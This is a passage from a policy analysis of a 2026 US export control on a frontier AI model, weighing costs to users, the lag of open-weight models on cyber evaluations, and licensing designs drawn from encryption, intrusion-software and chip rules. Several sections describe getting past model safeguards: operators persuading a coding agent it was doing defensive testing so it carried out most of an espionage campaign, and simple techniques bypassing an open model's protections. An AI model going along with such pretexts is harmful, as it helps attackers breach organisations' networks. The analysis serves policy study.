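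The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, points out that American users also lost access because Anthropic's sign-up form does not ask for nationality. Anthropic had an interest in stressing that Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people. That figure is the number of people who could use the model, and it does not measure how many had come to need it in three days.

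### How much the replies reduce the cost

Officials and some experts thought the danger to everyone justified such an interruption. The White House called the control "a last resort", according to CEPA. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reports that many experts found the restrictions understandable, given the fear of jailbreaks. Opinions varied even among security companies. Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security firm, told Bloomberg Government that Mythos did not necessarily need restricting yet, but that more capable models might.

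Anthropic's other models stayed online, which also supports the officials' case. Suppose Fable 5 was worth $50 a year more to an average user than the next-best model. Eighteen days without it would then cost that user about $2.50, and 10 million such users about $25 million. Preventing three attacks that each did $10 million of extra harm would outweigh that. These figures are invented, but they show why the average loss in June was probably far below the $1,000 in the earlier example. They don't include the harm to the hospital whose flaw an attacker found during those eighteen days.

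A short interruption disrupts legitimate users less, but it also prevents less harm, especially if attackers can wait until 1 July. Its brevity alone therefore doesn't show that the control was proportionate. A pause is more useful when someone uses it to remove the danger, as Anthropic did by training a new filter, but the company might have been able to do that with the model online.

### Whether users moved to other suppliers

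Critics expected the greatest harm to come later, as customers who had seen access cut off looked for suppliers outside US control. Graylin and Rosenwasser write of a loss of trust "that will be difficult to repair". Critics most often cite a figure from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models. Chinese models now account for most of the tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) used there.

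The Chinese share began rising long before the order. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found a Chinese majority in April. In August, Fortune (2026) reported a Chinese share above 60%, and 58% among American firms.

| Date | Chinese share of tokens | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Under 2% | Chinese open-weight models | Graylin and Rosenwasser |
| April 2025 | 15% | Nine largest vendors | CodeSOTA |
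| April 2026 | 52% | Nine largest vendors | CodeSOTA |
| First half of 2026 | About 61% | Most-used models | Graylin and Rosenwasser |
| Mid-July 2026 | 58% | Use by American firms | Fortune |
| August 2026 | Over 60% | Whole platform | Fortune |

The share grew by about three percentage points a month in the year to April 2026 and by roughly two a month from then until August. The figures do not all cover the same thing, so small differences mean little, but they show no sign of a jump after 12 June. According to the consultancy Sinolytics, Chinese models overtook American ones in February. Fortune (2026) reported that the four most-used models were all Chinese in the week of the order.

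Price explains the trend better than distrust of Washington does. Sinolytics compares DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.28 per million tokens of output, with Claude Opus 4.8 at $25, about 89 times as much. Free offers from Tencent and the American company Nvidia also produced a sudden jump in traffic, and Digital Today connects the gap to American companies' move away from flat-rate subscriptions. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes businesses as already moving to cheaper Chinese models. American firms' share is close to the overall figure, whereas one would expect it to be well below that of foreign firms if distrust of Washington were the main cause.

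OpenRouter is also a poor measure of the whole market. Its data excludes direct customers of Anthropic and OpenAI, and CodeSOTA warns that token counts understate vendors whose tokens cost 10 to 30 times more. A hospital that moved one difficult task from Claude to a Chinese model would hardly show up in token counts beside a company that used a free model to sort millions of emails.

Competitors tried to profit from the order. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders, and Japan's Sakana promoted a model as free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these releases as responses to the order. Because a model can't be trained overnight, the companies probably responded through timing and advertising. Their response shows that they thought customers were worried about restrictions on access, but it isn't evidence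 of what customers bought.

A better argument that restriction does lasting harm comes from satellite navigation. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and that after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo. Russia restored its GLONASS satellites and China developed BeiDou, and the three projects together cost tens of billions of dollars. Europeans kept using GPS throughout, so usage data from those years would not have shown the decision to build an alternative, and a few months of OpenRouter data might not show a similar decision about AI.

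Some governments and companies are already investing. RUSI reports that a British group including BAE Systems and Thales UK plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and that the European Commission has announced a package of measures on technological sovereignty. Both came so close to the order that work on them must have begun earlier, though the shutdown may make them easier to fund.

Frontier AI is harder to duplicate than satellites. The Decoder reports that European AI companies have fallen behind and Europe lacks large data centres and power generation. The cost of training leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power for such systems. Many allied governments may therefore keep buying American models while also paying for an open model they can run themselves in case Washington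 cuts them off again.

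## Whether restriction stops high-risk users

The losses a control imposes on hospitals, developers and allied governments are worth accepting only if the people it targets also lose something. An attacker who loses Fable 5 but can immediately download a nearly equal model has lost very little. The benefit of a control therefore depends on how much less capable high-risk users' best substitute is, and on how long that gap lasts.

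### What an attacker loses

Let *c*(*t*) be the harm per month that an attacker could do with the controlled model, *t* months after the control begins. Let *s*(*t*) be the harm per month that the same attacker could do with the best substitute. If the control lasts *T* months, the most harm it can prevent is

∫₀ᵀ [*c*(*t*) − *s*(*t*)] d*t*,

which is the monthly difference added up over the life of the control. This total is the *H* in the earlier threshold formula. Suppose, with invented figures, that Fable 5 would at first let an attacker do $600,000 more harm a month than the best substitute, and that open-weight models close this difference evenly over six months. A control that lasted all six months would prevent up to $1.8 million of harm, and one that lasted 18 days about $340,000.

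The real figure may be lower, because attackers can wait. If the control delays an attack on the hospital from June to July, it prevents the harm only if the hospital fixes the flaw in the meantime.

The best substitute also differs between attackers. A criminal may use a free open-weight model or a stolen login to the controlled model itself, while an intelligence agency also has its own experts. Because substitutes improve, a control on a named model becomes less effective each month. A government that wants to keep attackers at a disadvantage has to control each new generation of models, and each new control burdens legitimate users again.

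### How far behind open models are

Open-weight models are the substitute that governments can do least about. On 23 July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which covers two tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

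ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, from crashing the program to running an attacker's own code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the best open model in June, scored 24%. ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* gives an average of 76% for the top US models. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which the most capable models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

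The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

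The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The gap therefore shows what an attacker would gain from a closed model by bypassing its safeguards completely, and an ordinary Fable account offered much less. Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone, because Moonshot's hosting limited what the testers could run. The simulated network has no active defenders, was built with a way in and does not penalise actions that would set off alarms. On a real network, an attacker who needs several attempts may be caught before one succeeds.

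TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has released Kimi K3's weights. Anyone with enough hardware can therefore now run the model.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the gap in months by comparing open models with older closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. Open models in 2025 had been six to ten months behind. AISI warned that these results did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

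Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed that gap somewhat. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, it more than doubled its predecessor's scores on exploitation benchmarks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in late September that open models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived, five months after it. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Lee and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that has no such stake, estimated a slightly longer lag. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, they found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

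The lag in general ability can be shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a public closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, which put it level with Fable 5. Amazon's report had led to the June order, and less than six months later the company published the weights of a model about as capable as Fable 5 by this general measure.

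| Date | Open-weight model | Ability compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days | Raschka |
| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days | Raschka |

The methods differ too much for the table to show whether the cyber gap widened between July and October. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. This may be because developers can tune a model to a test they have seen. None of these estimates covers models that laboratories have not released.

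### Time for defenders to patch

AISI calls the gap preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic took this approach when it gave Mythos Preview only to its Glasswing partners, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that there was still no sign of a comparable rise in attacks. This is the expected result if the head start worked, but it does not show how many attacks the patches prevented.

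Defenders must also patch the flaws they find, and as Krikorian reported, open-source projects had patched few of theirs by late May. A patch can also help attackers, because an open-source project may publish a fix before users receive the update containing it. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman et al., 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to build working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. A hospital that installs updates late therefore gains little from months of early access.

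Defenders also get a head start only if they have the model while attackers do not. Glasswing gave them that advantage without any export control, and the June order partly removed it by also cutting the partners off from Mythos 5. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order, and CAISI judged that it probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at the time. Because open models kept improving, defenders lost part of their lead each day that neither side had Mythos 5. The head-start argument is therefore a good reason to keep a model from attackers, but it counts against an order that also takes the model from defenders.

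### Attackers who can manage without the best model

In June, Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the Five Eyes intelligence allies no longer believed anyone could limit these capabilities to well-meaning users. That view looks right for ordinary crime, but it was premature for the most difficult attacks, since Kimi K3 failed a month later to complete a single exploit on ExploitBench.

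Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed attackers' lower costs largely to hacking frameworks, which are programs that steer a model through an attack. Attackers combine these with cheap open models or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use one such framework, Artex, which was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October.

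The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. Attackers who get in through a forgotten key or an unprotected interface would lose almost nothing if a government cut off their access to Fable 5. Open models are also cheap enough for them to make repeated attempts. In AISI's tests, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

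Some attackers presumably buy illicit access from resellers because closed models are more useful to them than free ones, or easier to use. If so, losing that access would hinder them. But their purchases also show how people can evade a control on hosted access. A rule against foreign persons does not stop a reseller who holds American accounts. The NCSC did not say how many attacks relied on resold access.

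Capable adversaries have got around restrictions on AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly 30 organisations. Its operators persuaded the model that it was doing defensive security testing, and the model then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

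Because the group used Anthropic's service, it had to disguise its purpose, rely on accounts the company could close, and leave the company a record of its methods. A restriction that determined adversaries can evade may still slow them down and expose them.

Controls help most against attacks that open models cannot yet carry out. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every run they completed, again with safeguards off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An attacker whose best model is like Sol would probably fail every time at such a network, however little each attempt cost, so a lag of a few months can matter a great deal when models improve this fast.

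The people who lose most from a control are therefore those who want to attack well-defended targets but cannot get illicit access to a closed model or keep it for long. Nobody has published an estimate of how many there are. A provider can also restrict the few advanced abilities that make these users dangerous without withdrawing the whole model, as Anthropic tried to do with Fable's filters.

### Where export controls can still reach open models

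Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights. He argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". The most obvious candidate is the period before publication, when an American developer's weights are still private and sending them abroad can require a licence. After publication there is little left to license, and the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule exempted open models.

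The US government debated a ban on open models over the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026). A ban on American releases would have done little to hinder attackers, because they could still have used Chinese open models, the best of which Raschka puts about three months ahead of the best American one. The Chinese government could have stopped the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its draft rules give open releases an automatic licence.

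Chips are a more promising target, because large models need them for both training and use. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most attackers would have to rent hardware from a company that some government can regulate. That government may not be the American one, though, and smaller models run on machines people already own. Chip controls may also miss the step that makes a model dangerous. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training, which probably needed far fewer chips than training a new base model would have.

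A government could also limit bulk querying of the closed models that other laboratories learn from. This would make distillation harder and might lengthen the gap, although it is unclear by how much.

None of these measures affects a copy that an attacker has already downloaded and can strip of its safeguards. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's protections and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The protections do not seem to have been strong, since simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues.

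### Whether restriction drives users out of sight

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restriction can make matters worse. People who lose access to a model and have no supervised alternative turn to informal channels, foreign providers and copies they run themselves, where authorities see less of what they do. This is plausible, but his evidence is indirect.

In Gomes's best-documented example, the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case shows that buyers will evade hardware controls, but not how many others gave up or made do with less. He also points out that by 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models. Open models are cheap and easy to adapt, so people had good reasons to use them even without government restrictions.

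He also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This suggests that people ignore bans they find inconvenient. But the survey concerned employers' rules, and many public AI tools are hosted services whose providers can monitor use. Employees who used those services had not switched to private copies that nobody can supervise.

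None of this evidence comes from tracking the same users before and after a government restricts a model. The June order was a chance to do that, and the OpenRouter figures showed no jump towards Chinese models.

Gomes proposes building checks into chips so that authorities could verify what people run on them, even when the model is open. He acknowledges that older chips without these checks would remain in use. He also expects monitored and subsidised services to keep more users where auditors can see them, though people set on evading oversight would still leave. Displacement is therefore partly a problem because auditors can no longer see legitimate users, who would have stayed if they had an acceptable monitored service.

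Attackers who switch from a closed model to an open one give up some capability but gain privacy. Anthropic noticed the 2025 espionage campaign because the group was using Anthropic's service. If the same group ran GLM-5.3 on its own machines, no AI company would see the requests. As long as open models are much weaker, a government may reasonably accept losing that visibility to deny attackers the best tools. The case for doing so weakens as open models catch up, because attackers give up less capability by switching, while investigators still lose the same visibility.

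## Licences tied to end use and end user

The hospital in Lyon lost access to Fable 5 in June because Commerce's licence requirement for the model applied to every foreign person. Commerce could instead require a licence only for certain purposes or customers. The hospital would then not need one, and officials could spend their time on the few customers who worried them. But this works only if someone can find out what a customer really intends to do with the model.

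### How a licence can follow a purpose

Suppose US rules required a licence for any foreign company that wanted to use an AI model to break into networks, even as a test, and a security company in Singapore wanted to use Mythos 5 to test hospitals' defences. Anthropic, as the exporter, would apply to BIS and describe the customer, any intermediaries and the intended use. The customer would sign an end-use statement, promising to test only networks whose owners had agreed and not to share its access to the model. For some exports to China, the Chinese commerce ministry issues the statement, so a government also backs the promise.

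BIS and the other departments that review the application can refuse it, approve it, or approve it with conditions. For instance, they can require that only named employees use the model and that the company report every six months which networks it tested. Officials can later ask for records or visit the company, and revoke the licence if the company has broken its promises.

The officials' default position also affects whether an exporter gets a licence. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. Exporters still needed a licence for these chips.

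Some purpose-based controls on AI already exist. Avellar and Grunewald note that Americans and American companies that help to train a model for a company based in an arms-embargoed country may need a licence if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS can require this because it controls some activities of Americans as well as exports. A similar rule for hosted models might avoid the dispute over whether access is an export. It could forbid Anthropic to serve foreign military intelligence without restricting the Lyon hospital, though officers who used a front company would still be hard to find.

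Exporters can't avoid end-use and end-user rules by not asking questions. BIS's guidance lists "red flags", such as an order that does not fit the buyer's stated needs, and an exporter who notices one must inquire further. BIS also warns against "self-blinding", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing their plans.

### The case for regulating uses

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, points out that no single law regulates how companies build computers, but anyone who uses a computer to commit a crime is liable for it. He thinks lawmakers should treat AI the same way. Perault wrote this for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and would benefit from lighter rules on developers. His argument is still a good one for the hospital programmer, because under his approach the law would punish the person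 who broke into her network and place no requirements on her.

Under the American ban on fake product reviews, for example, the Federal Trade Commission pursues people who post or sell fake reviews, but not the companies whose models can write them. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* supports this approach, partly because a model has no obvious way to tell a spammer from a real customer who wants help with an honest review.

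Software flaws present the same difficulty with higher stakes. To repair a flaw, the hospital programmer has to know where it is and how someone could trigger it, and an attacker needs the same information. The programmer may also need a working attack to test her repair. Amazon's researchers got help from Fable 5 by asking it to fix code. A user's purpose can also change after the model answers, for example if a tester who found a flaw in good faith later decides to sell it.

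The commission can act after a fake review appears, and each review does little harm. Once a criminal has copied a hospital's patient records, the damage is done, and he may live in a country that will not extradite him. Punishing bad uses therefore deters some people but does little about attackers beyond the reach of the courts. An end-use licence is meant to fill that gap by putting a duty on the exporter before the harm occurs. The exporter must then recognise the bad use in advance, which the commission does not ask of AI companies.

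Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules for frontier AI should target large developers rather than models or uses. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, because their risky products change too quickly for rules about each product. A developer can test its filters and guard its weights, and a customer's end-use statement is no substitute for either. But this approach doesn't settle which customers a developer should serve, and Carnegie doesn't claim it is the only way to regulate. A government could hold Anthropic responsible for its safeguards and still require licences for a few dangerous uses.

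### Encryption

Until 1996 the State Department treated strong encryption as a munition, so a company generally needed an arms-export licence to sell it abroad. That year President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department. At first Commerce gave easier terms mainly to weaker products and to companies that promised to add a way for the authorities to recover the keys.

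In 1998 the US Commerce Department began to distinguish between customers by letting companies sell strong encryption to banks, insurers, medical organisations and online merchants in several dozen countries. In January 2000 it allowed sales to most other private customers, and let companies sell ordinary retail encryption products to foreign governments.

The present licence exception, in section 740.17 of the Export Administration Regulations, works broadly like this:

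| Product | What the exporter does first | Private customers | Government customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary products, such as most office software | Classifies the product itself and in many cases reports it to BIS once a year | No licence | No licence |
| Specialised components, such as encryption chips and programming toolkits | Submits the product to BIS and waits 30 days | No licence | No licence |
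| The most sensitive products, such as high-capacity network equipment and tools for penetrating networks | Submits the product to BIS and waits 30 days | Usually no licence | Often a licence, outside a list of mostly European allies |

The exception does not cover customers in a few embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea. For everyone else, BIS reviews a sensitive product once, and the company can then sell it to thousands of private customers without asking what they want to encrypt. The exporter has to find out whether the customer is a government, which is usually easy. The regulations exclude banks, schools and civil medical organisations from the definition of a government, so a state hospital does not need a licence merely because the state runs it.

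Separating government customers from private ones made sense because one of Washington's main worries was that foreign governments would use encryption to hide their communications from American intelligence. Officials accepted that some buyers would be misclassified, since an intelligence agency can buy encryption through a front company. By 2000 foreign companies also sold strong encryption, so a strict American rule would have cost American companies sales while doing little to keep encryption from anyone.

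For a hacking model, a rule copied from the encryption exception would miss many of the dangerous users, because criminal gangs are private customers and would be exempt along with hospitals. The first column of the table is more useful. Officials could leave ordinary models alone and examine only those with unusual hacking abilities, although they would have to repeat the review as models improved.

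### Intrusion software

In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control tools for creating, delivering and directing "intrusion software". They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

BIS proposed its version in May 2015, which would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with a policy of presumptive denial for tools that used flaws unknown to the software's maker. Security researchers and companies protested because people who defend systems routinely exchange attack code. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product often sends the company a small program that demonstrates it, and under the proposal she might have needed a licence first. Google warned that it might have to apply for thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences.

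BIS never adopted that version. The United States went back to Wassenaar, with advice from experts including Katie Moussouris, and in 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to report flaws or respond to attacks. In October 2021, BIS published a new rule that took effect in March 2022. It controls the tools but includes a broad licence exception for authorised cybersecurity exports (section 740.22 of the regulations).

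Under this exception, a company can send security tools to most private customers in most countries without a licence. The exception is narrower for private customers in China, Russia and other countries of particular concern. It still covers many exports to banks, insurers and civil medical institutions there, as well as exchanges with private parties to report flaws or respond to an attack. Exports to governments in a longer list of countries generally need a licence. Nobody may use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient will use the tool on a computer system without its owner's permission.

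The owner's permission distinguishes the three users better than their nationality or the code they submit. The programmer acts for the hospital and the tester for the bank, but the attacker acts for neither. An exporter does not have to prove permission every time, but can't ignore signs that it is missing. The exemption for reporting flaws depends on who receives the information. Sending details of a flaw counts as disclosure if they go to the people responsible for fixing it, but not if they go to someone who collects attack tools.

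Some of the burden remains. Microsoft objected that researchers working across borders would have to establish whether a foreign contact was acting for a government, which a name and email address may not reveal, but BIS kept the restriction. The intrusion software case is a good precedent for correcting a rule that is too broad. However, the correction took more than six years, and a frontier AI model would have become ordinary long before then.

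### Validated end users

Officials can also approve a customer once, so that exporters can send it specified items without an individual licence for each shipment. BIS has done this since 2007 through its validated end-user programme, which began with companies in China. A committee from several agencies considers a company's record of civilian work, its ability to follow the rules and its willingness to let American officials inspect its sites.

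In 2024 BIS extended the programme to data centres. Avellar and Grunewald note that data centre operators in the programme have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A validated data centre may serve many customers, so officials judge the operator and rely on it to control who uses the machines.

A customer can lose approval because policy has changed, even if it has kept its promises. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) appeared alongside a rule that removed companies from the programme. In 2025 BIS decided to end the approved status of Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China, calling their special treatment a loophole.

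Commerce's June list of institutions that could have Mythos 5 again resembled the validated end user programme, except that validated end users apply and meet published criteria. A standing version of that list would be practical for a model like Mythos, whose developer already deals with a limited number of organisations. The Lyon hospital could apply, or a national health agency could apply on behalf of many hospitals.

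### The chip rule of November 2026

The interim rule that removed the AI Diffusion Rule also contains the latest American attempt at end-use control. BIS (2026) says the control is meant to stop companies from getting round existing chip restrictions by renting machines in third countries.

An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will supply a "significant" amount of computing to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The same rule applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so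 the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

A Malaysian data centre could therefore rent 500 H100s to a Chinese carmaker without triggering this part of the rule, but not 1,000. Splitting the 1,000 between two buildings and running them as one system would not avoid the threshold, because the rule counts linked data centres together. If the data centre first rented the 1,000 to a local customer and later switched them to the carmaker, it would need a licence at that point. Data centres that already supplied more than the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

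The number was presumably chosen with model training in mind. A customer running 760 H100s all year at 40% of peak speed would perform about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights. A student in Shanghai who rents one chip for an afternoon is far below it.

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social media feed. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption depends strictly on purpose. A Chinese retailer can rent thousands of chips to recommend shoes without a licence, but needs one to train a large language model on them. Because the same chips can do both jobs, somebody has to check that the retailer has not started using them to train a language model.

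A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. A Malaysian company that wants the chips for drug research will therefore generally need a licence, even if an American competitor in Malaysia does not. The authorities can more easily question and punish an American parent, which is a reason for the difference, but having such a parent is weak evidence of how the chips will be used. The exemption doesn't apply to the other part of the rule, so the supplier still needs a licence if the American company rents 1,000 H100s to the Chinese carmaker.

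The rule is better targeted than the order on Fable 5 because it considers a customer's connections together with the quantity and purpose of its use. Officials then review applications case by case. The rule is too recent for anyone to know how often they will approve them.

### Whether these designs suit hosted models

The chip rule does not directly cover a model that Anthropic runs in the United States, because no chip leaves the country. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the new rule narrows, but does not fully reverse, BIS's long-held view that remote use of hosted software is not an export. Congress or BIS would probably have to change the law before officials could license access to hosted models in the same way.

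A threshold on quantity would be easy to apply, since providers already count each customer's usage for billing. It would work against laboratories that query a model in bulk to distil it, but would hardly affect hackers. A long attack on AISI's simulated network used only about $85 worth of Claude, less than many honest companies spend in a day. Avellar and Grunewald similarly warn, in the case of chips, that some of the worst uses may not need exceptional amounts of computing.

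Individual licences would be far too slow for most users. The regulations give the agencies up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, and time spent on some checks abroad doesn't count towards that limit. At the 0.5% daily chance of attack in the earlier example, a hospital that waited 90 days for its licence would have about a 36% chance of suffering the break-in it was trying to prevent.

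The number of applications would make the delay worse. If each of the 600,000 foreign accounts in the earlier example needed one hour of an official's time, the work would occupy more than 300 people for a year. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology even for its existing duties. They say the $450 million the administration has requested for the bureau in fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the gap.

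A workable rule for a service with millions of users would have to let nearly all of them in without an application, as the encryption and cybersecurity exceptions do. Officials could keep individual licences for the few organisations that wanted a model with reduced safeguards, and give validated status to the regular customers among them. They could also validate the provider, as they do with data centres, and make it responsible for applying the conditions. This is close to Carnegie's idea of regulating the company. It puts the daily decisions with the only party that sees the requests, but it also gives a private company much of the power to decide who counts as dangerous.

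### False declarations and later checks

A customer who intends to break the law will readily sign a false statement. The signature is still somewhat useful because it makes the lie easier to prosecute and gives the provider grounds to close the account. These penalties do little to deter foreign attackers who use invented names.

Physical inspections don't fully solve the problem. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers filled a site after the real machines had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald still rate on-site inspection as highly effective, provided inspectors check people's credentials and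 confirm that the equipment works.

Even an honest inspection of chips shows where they are and perhaps how busy they are, but not why. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of cloud providers that would estimate each customer's computing from four numbers:

total operations = peak operations per second × share of the peak in use × seconds × number of chips.

An auditor can check the result against electricity use and bills. This would show whether a retailer used far more computing than recommending shoes requires, though a large retailer might hide some training among its normal work. A customer could also divide the work between several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud. Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits as moderately effective.

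Providers of hosted models can compare a customer's declaration with its requests. If a customer has declared that it will only test its own website, and its agents start scanning a hospital's network, the provider can see the mismatch within minutes. To do so, the provider has to keep and examine logs. Some customers will have good reason to dislike this, such as a law firm that has a duty to protect its clients' secrets. If BIS applied its guidance on self-blinding to hosted models, a provider could not delete logs merely to avoid learning about misuse. BIS would have to say whether a provider could delete them to protect such secrets.

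The provider can also ask for proof of the system owner's permission. A tester who says a bank has hired her could place a verification code from the provider on the bank's server, much as website owners do when they apply for a security certificate. An outside attacker normally can't do this, although someone who has already broken in might. If a user pastes source code into a chat window, there may be no server to check, so the provider would have to ask the bank.

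BIS could pay for some of this checking indirectly. Avellar and Grunewald favour accredited private auditors, whose reports would let officials concentrate on the riskiest cases, but no such system exists yet. BIS already asks for more information when a supplier knows its customer less well. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Federal Register, 2025) describes a rule that requires chip factories to vet new customers and improves reporting on newer customers, who may be more likely to divert chips. Model providers could report in the same way on new business customers that ask for advanced hacking abilities.

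Legitimate work on software flaws also leaves evidence. A tester gives the client a report, and a researcher tells the software's maker, who may publish a fix. A licence could require its holder to show that it reported the flaws it found with the model to someone who could fix them. An attacker could report most flaws and keep one secret, so the provider would have to compare the reports with its own logs. Nuclear inspectors checked only what Iraq declared and failed to detect its secret weapons programme before the early 1990s, so they now also consider wider information about a country's nuclear abilities.

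Volunteers who look for flaws in open-source software are the hardest users to license by end use and end user. Anyone may study the code, so volunteers often have no authorisation that a licensing authority could check, and many have no employer to vouch for them. A record of flaws reported to the project would be the best evidence of good intentions, but a newcomer needs access to a capable model before she can build that record.

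## Customer checks and tiered access

Under tiered access, a provider can start a newcomer who looks for flaws in open-source software on a restricted version of its model, then lift restrictions as she shows who she is and what she does. This depends on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks have long run on people who open accounts.

Suppose the hospital in Lyon asks an AI company for a version of its model with fewer limits on security work. A full KYC scheme would have six steps:

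1. The hospital identifies itself by its legal name, address and registration number, and names the employee who is applying.
2. The provider verifies these details against an official register and checks the employee's passport.
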